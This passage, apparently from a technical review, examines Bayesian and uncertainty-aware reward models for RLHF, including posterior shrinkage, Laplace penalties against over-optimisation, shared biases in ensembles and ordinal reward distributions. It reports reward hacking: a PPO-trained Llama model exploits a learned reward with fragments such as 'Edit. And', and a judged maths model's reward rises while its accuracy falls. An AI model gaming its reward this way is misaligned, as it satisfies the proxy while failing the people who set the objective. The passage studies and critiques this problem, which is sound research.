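The features φ are the language model's hidden states, averaged over the text and rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They stay fixed, so only the weights θ are unknown. With Llama 3.2 1B, there are 2,048 of these weights. Each has the same normal prior, centred on zero. The likelihood multiplies the gap between the two texts' rewards by a fixed number α, which plays the same role as β.

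This posterior has no exact formula, so the program fits an independent normal distribution to each weight by maximising the ELBO. Unlike AVRIL, it averages the log-likelihood over sampled reward functions and needs no consistency weight λ, so the width of the distribution does depend on the data. Bou and colleagues divide the pairs into five equal parts and use the posterior from each part as the prior for the next.

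A posterior over reward functions also separates noise in the data from ignorance about the reward. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted label. The noise is the average entropy that would remain if we knew the reward function, and the rest is the mutual information between the label and the reward function, which measures the ignorance. If two equally probable reward functions both give a 50 per cent chance that the first text is preferable, the entropy is one bit, and all of it is noise. If one gives 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, the total is still one bit, but 0.53 bits of it come from not knowing which reward function is right, and more data could remove only that part.

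### A posterior that can only shrink

Bou and colleagues tracked the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which here is the sum of the weights' log variances. This sum fell in every round. They also compared the five-round procedure with a single round.

| Llama 3.2 1B | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Area under the curve for detecting toxic texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
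| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Mutual information, single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |

Bou and colleagues conclude that updating in rounds makes the reward far more identifiable. The change in the log-determinant means that the typical standard deviation of a weight fell by only 16 per cent, which over 2,048 weights shrank the posterior's volume by a factor of about 10^152. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the log-determinant was lower still, at −1,285, which they interpret as a tighter posterior. But that model has 4,096 weights, and these were individually less certain on average, with a mean log-variance of −0.31, against −0.44 for the smaller model.

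The rounds themselves also probably did not cause the change, because exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive in five parts or all at once. If the single round used only a fifth of the pairs, the five-round posterior is narrower because it was fitted to more data. If both used all the pairs, the difference comes from the approximation, perhaps because five rounds of 3,000 training steps brought the fit closer to its optimum than one round did.

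A more basic problem is that this posterior narrows whether or not the model is right. Consider a reward with one weight, a prior variance of 1, and pairs whose features differ by 1, with α = 1. If p is the predicted probability of the recorded preference, each pair adds p(1 − p), which is never negative, to the precision (one divided by the variance). Suppose a fair coin decides the labels of 100 pairs and lands heads 50 times. The best weight is zero, p is one half, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.20. If 88 of the 100 labels agree instead, the standard deviation falls only to 0.28, so the posterior is wider than the one fitted to pure noise.

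Bou and colleagues suggest that an expanding posterior would reveal conflicting data or a wrong model. With their approximation, however, it would be a sign of incomplete training. Each pair increases the precision of each weight or leaves it unchanged, so the posterior can't expand from one round to the next if the fit has fully converged.

Calibration is a better test of the model, and Bou and colleagues report that the predictions are well calibrated. They give a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, of 0.053 for pairs. When the reward orders a pair wrongly, it gives the chosen text a probability below one half, so the squared difference is at least 0.25. Since 24.8 per cent of pairs are in the wrong order, the Brier score must be at least 0.062. The reported accuracy and Brier score therefore can't describe the same predictions,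 which makes the calibration results hard to trust.

### Distance from the training data

Across texts inside and outside the training distribution, the variance of the reward correlated at 0.989 with the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, a distance that accounts for the spread and correlation of the features. Bou and colleagues take this as confirmation that the posterior identifies inputs where the reward is unreliable.

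A correlation of this kind follows largely from the form of the reward. If σᵢ² is the variance of weight i, the variance of the reward is

σ₁² φ₁(o)² + σ₂² φ₂(o)² + …

Rescaling puts the average training text at zero on every feature. A text twice as far from that average in the same direction has four times the variance, whatever labels the training pairs had. This is already true under the prior. The formula also gives the average text zero variance, although pairs contain no information about the level of its reward.

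The variance can still help an auditor find unusual inputs. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords, it distinguished the affected texts from clean ones with an area under the curve of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the mean reward and little better than chance for the toxicity classifier. But given the correlation of 0.989, the distance alone might have worked about as well, and it requires no posterior.

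### Training on the mean

Bou and colleagues then trained the baseline with PPO on the reward from each round. Llama 3.2 1B learned to hack the first round's reward. It abandoned the topic and wrote fragments such as "Edit. And". Training was also unstable, and the final toxicity was higher than with later rewards. Averaged over five runs, the rewards from the second round onwards reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, and the sample texts were fluent.

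This result is more persuasive than the shrinking volume, because a reward that failed to capture the objective would probably not have reproduced the objective's effect. The result covers one objective and very short texts. On a second task, helpfulness, the learned reward ordered about 73 per cent of pairs correctly, but Bou and colleagues did not train a policy on it.

The result is weak evidence about the value of a posterior, because PPO used only its mean. The improvement after the first round most likely occurred because more pairs made the mean more accurate. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on one fifth of the pairs, then two fifths and so on, might have improved in the same way. The first posterior was wider, but its width did not prevent the hacking because the training objective did not depend on it.

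### Penalising uncertain rewards

Optimisation selects responses partly for the reward model's mistakes, a problem called over-optimisation. If all the responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's error on each is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the model overrates the highest-scoring of 16 responses by 1.8 on average, and the highest-scoring of 12,500 by 3.9. A penalty for uncertainty helps only if the estimated uncertainty is larger for responses where the reward model is more likely to be wrong.

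Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested such a penalty. They first train a reward model on pairs in the usual way, adjusting only a set of small added matrices (a technique called LoRA). They then apply the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior over those weights with a normal distribution centred on their trained values. The more steeply the posterior density falls away from a trained value, the smaller the variance. This gives each response's reward a mean and a standard deviation, and the selection uses

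mean − k × standard deviation,

or the same formula with the variance. If one response has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has 2 and 0.5, the mean favours the first. With k = 1, the adjusted rewards are 1 and 1.5, so the second wins.

In the experiment, a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled pairs for a 70-million-parameter reward model, which then selected among up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the gold score of the selected responses eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. Yang and colleagues found that the penalty helped considerably and that its two versions performed similarly. Averaging several reward models also did much better than using one, and adding the Laplace penalty to that average improved the results further. The paper's conclusion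 extends the finding to reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-N.

Here the width of a posterior limited over-optimisation, which neither AVA nor the Alignment Auditor has shown. But the set-up was favourable because the gold model had labelled every training pair, so the small model's errors came from its size and limited data. If human annotators all favour confident answers, more pairs narrow the posterior around a reward for confidence, and the penalty shrinks where it is needed. Developers must also choose k, usually without a gold reward to check it against.

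*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating this uncertainty, but not their effects on a trained policy. One is a linear reward like the Alignment Auditor's, with a Laplace approximation. To save computation, the experiments follow earlier work and leave out the factor p(1 − p). The posterior's width then depends only on which texts appear in the pairs, so reversing every annotator's choice would leave it unchanged. The methods were ranked by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. This version still ranked highest in most settings, but no method ranked highest in all of them. The starting model had more influence than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model's features fixed did much better when those features came from a model already trained on 26 million preference pairs.

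A posterior can also make a reward model easier to adapt. The method in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a posterior from a few demonstrations in the model's context, so a developer can change what the model rewards without retraining it.

### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble is a group of reward models that differ in their random starting points or training data. The spread of their scores is a rough substitute for the width of a posterior. Developers can use the average score, the average minus a multiple of the spread, or the lowest score.

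The spread can be misleading because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose one member gives two responses scores of 2 and 0, and another gives them 12 and 10. The gap is 2 in both cases, but each response's score has a standard deviation of about 7 across the two members. *RewardUQ* adds a term to the loss that keeps each member's scores centred on zero, and warns that developers often overlook this step.

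Averaging reduces only the errors that ensemble members do not share. Suppose five members each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and all five overrate long answers by 1 point. Averaging reduces the standard deviation to about 0.45, but the average still overrates long answers by 1 point. The spread among members does not reveal this bias, because all five share it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If the n members are right on average, the true reward of a policy trained on the ensemble approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n as n grows. If they share a bias, the policy approaches the one that is best for the biased reward.

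Experiments have found that models used together can share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preferences to test ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and ensembles whose members also differed in pretraining. Several of the reward hacks it studied persisted with both kinds. The paper contrasts this with more optimistic results by Coste and colleagues, who used synthetic labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on school mathematics with several models as judges. The combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with one judge.

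The same limit applies to the posteriors of Yang and colleagues and of Bou and colleagues. In each posterior, the sampled reward functions all use the same features and fit the same labels, so a mistake in the features or labels can affect every sample.

### Distributions over a response's score

A reward model can also output a distribution without representing uncertainty about its weights. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a language model rate a response from 1 to 9 and uses the probabilities of the nine digits as a distribution over the response's quality. Training on a pair raises the probability that a score drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. In a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing this objective with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points across the benchmarks.

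The width of this distribution represents ambiguity in the response's quality, including disagreement between annotators. The width need not increase for unfamiliar text, where over-optimisation is most likely. It also depends on how the objective handles ties. When annotators are evenly split between two responses, the model fits best if it predicts a probability of 50 per cent for each preference. If it gives both responses a score of 5 with certainty, each probability is zero, because a tie counts for neither. If it spreads both evenly over the nine scores, each probability is 44 per cent. It can reach 50 per cent by, for example, giving one response a certain 5 and the other an even chance of 1 or 9. The model then shows no uncertainty about one response and a lot about the other, although annotators preferred each equally often.

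Labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual responses reduce this freedom and show the level of the reward, which pairs do not. When training included them, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. However, the method uses only the mean of the nine scores as the final reward. The paper lists a penalty for variance or entropy as future work, so its effect on over-optimisation is unknown.

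*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's uncertainty to stabilise GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. The reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward, with the median as the score and the width of an interval between quantiles as the uncertainty. A conformal method calibrates the intervals against data with known outcomes to guarantee how often they contain the outcome. Standard conformal guarantees hold for new responses that resemble the calibration data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from such responses, so the intervals may become unreliable just as the policy begins to exploit the reward model, unless the developer keeps collecting new judgements to recalibrate them.
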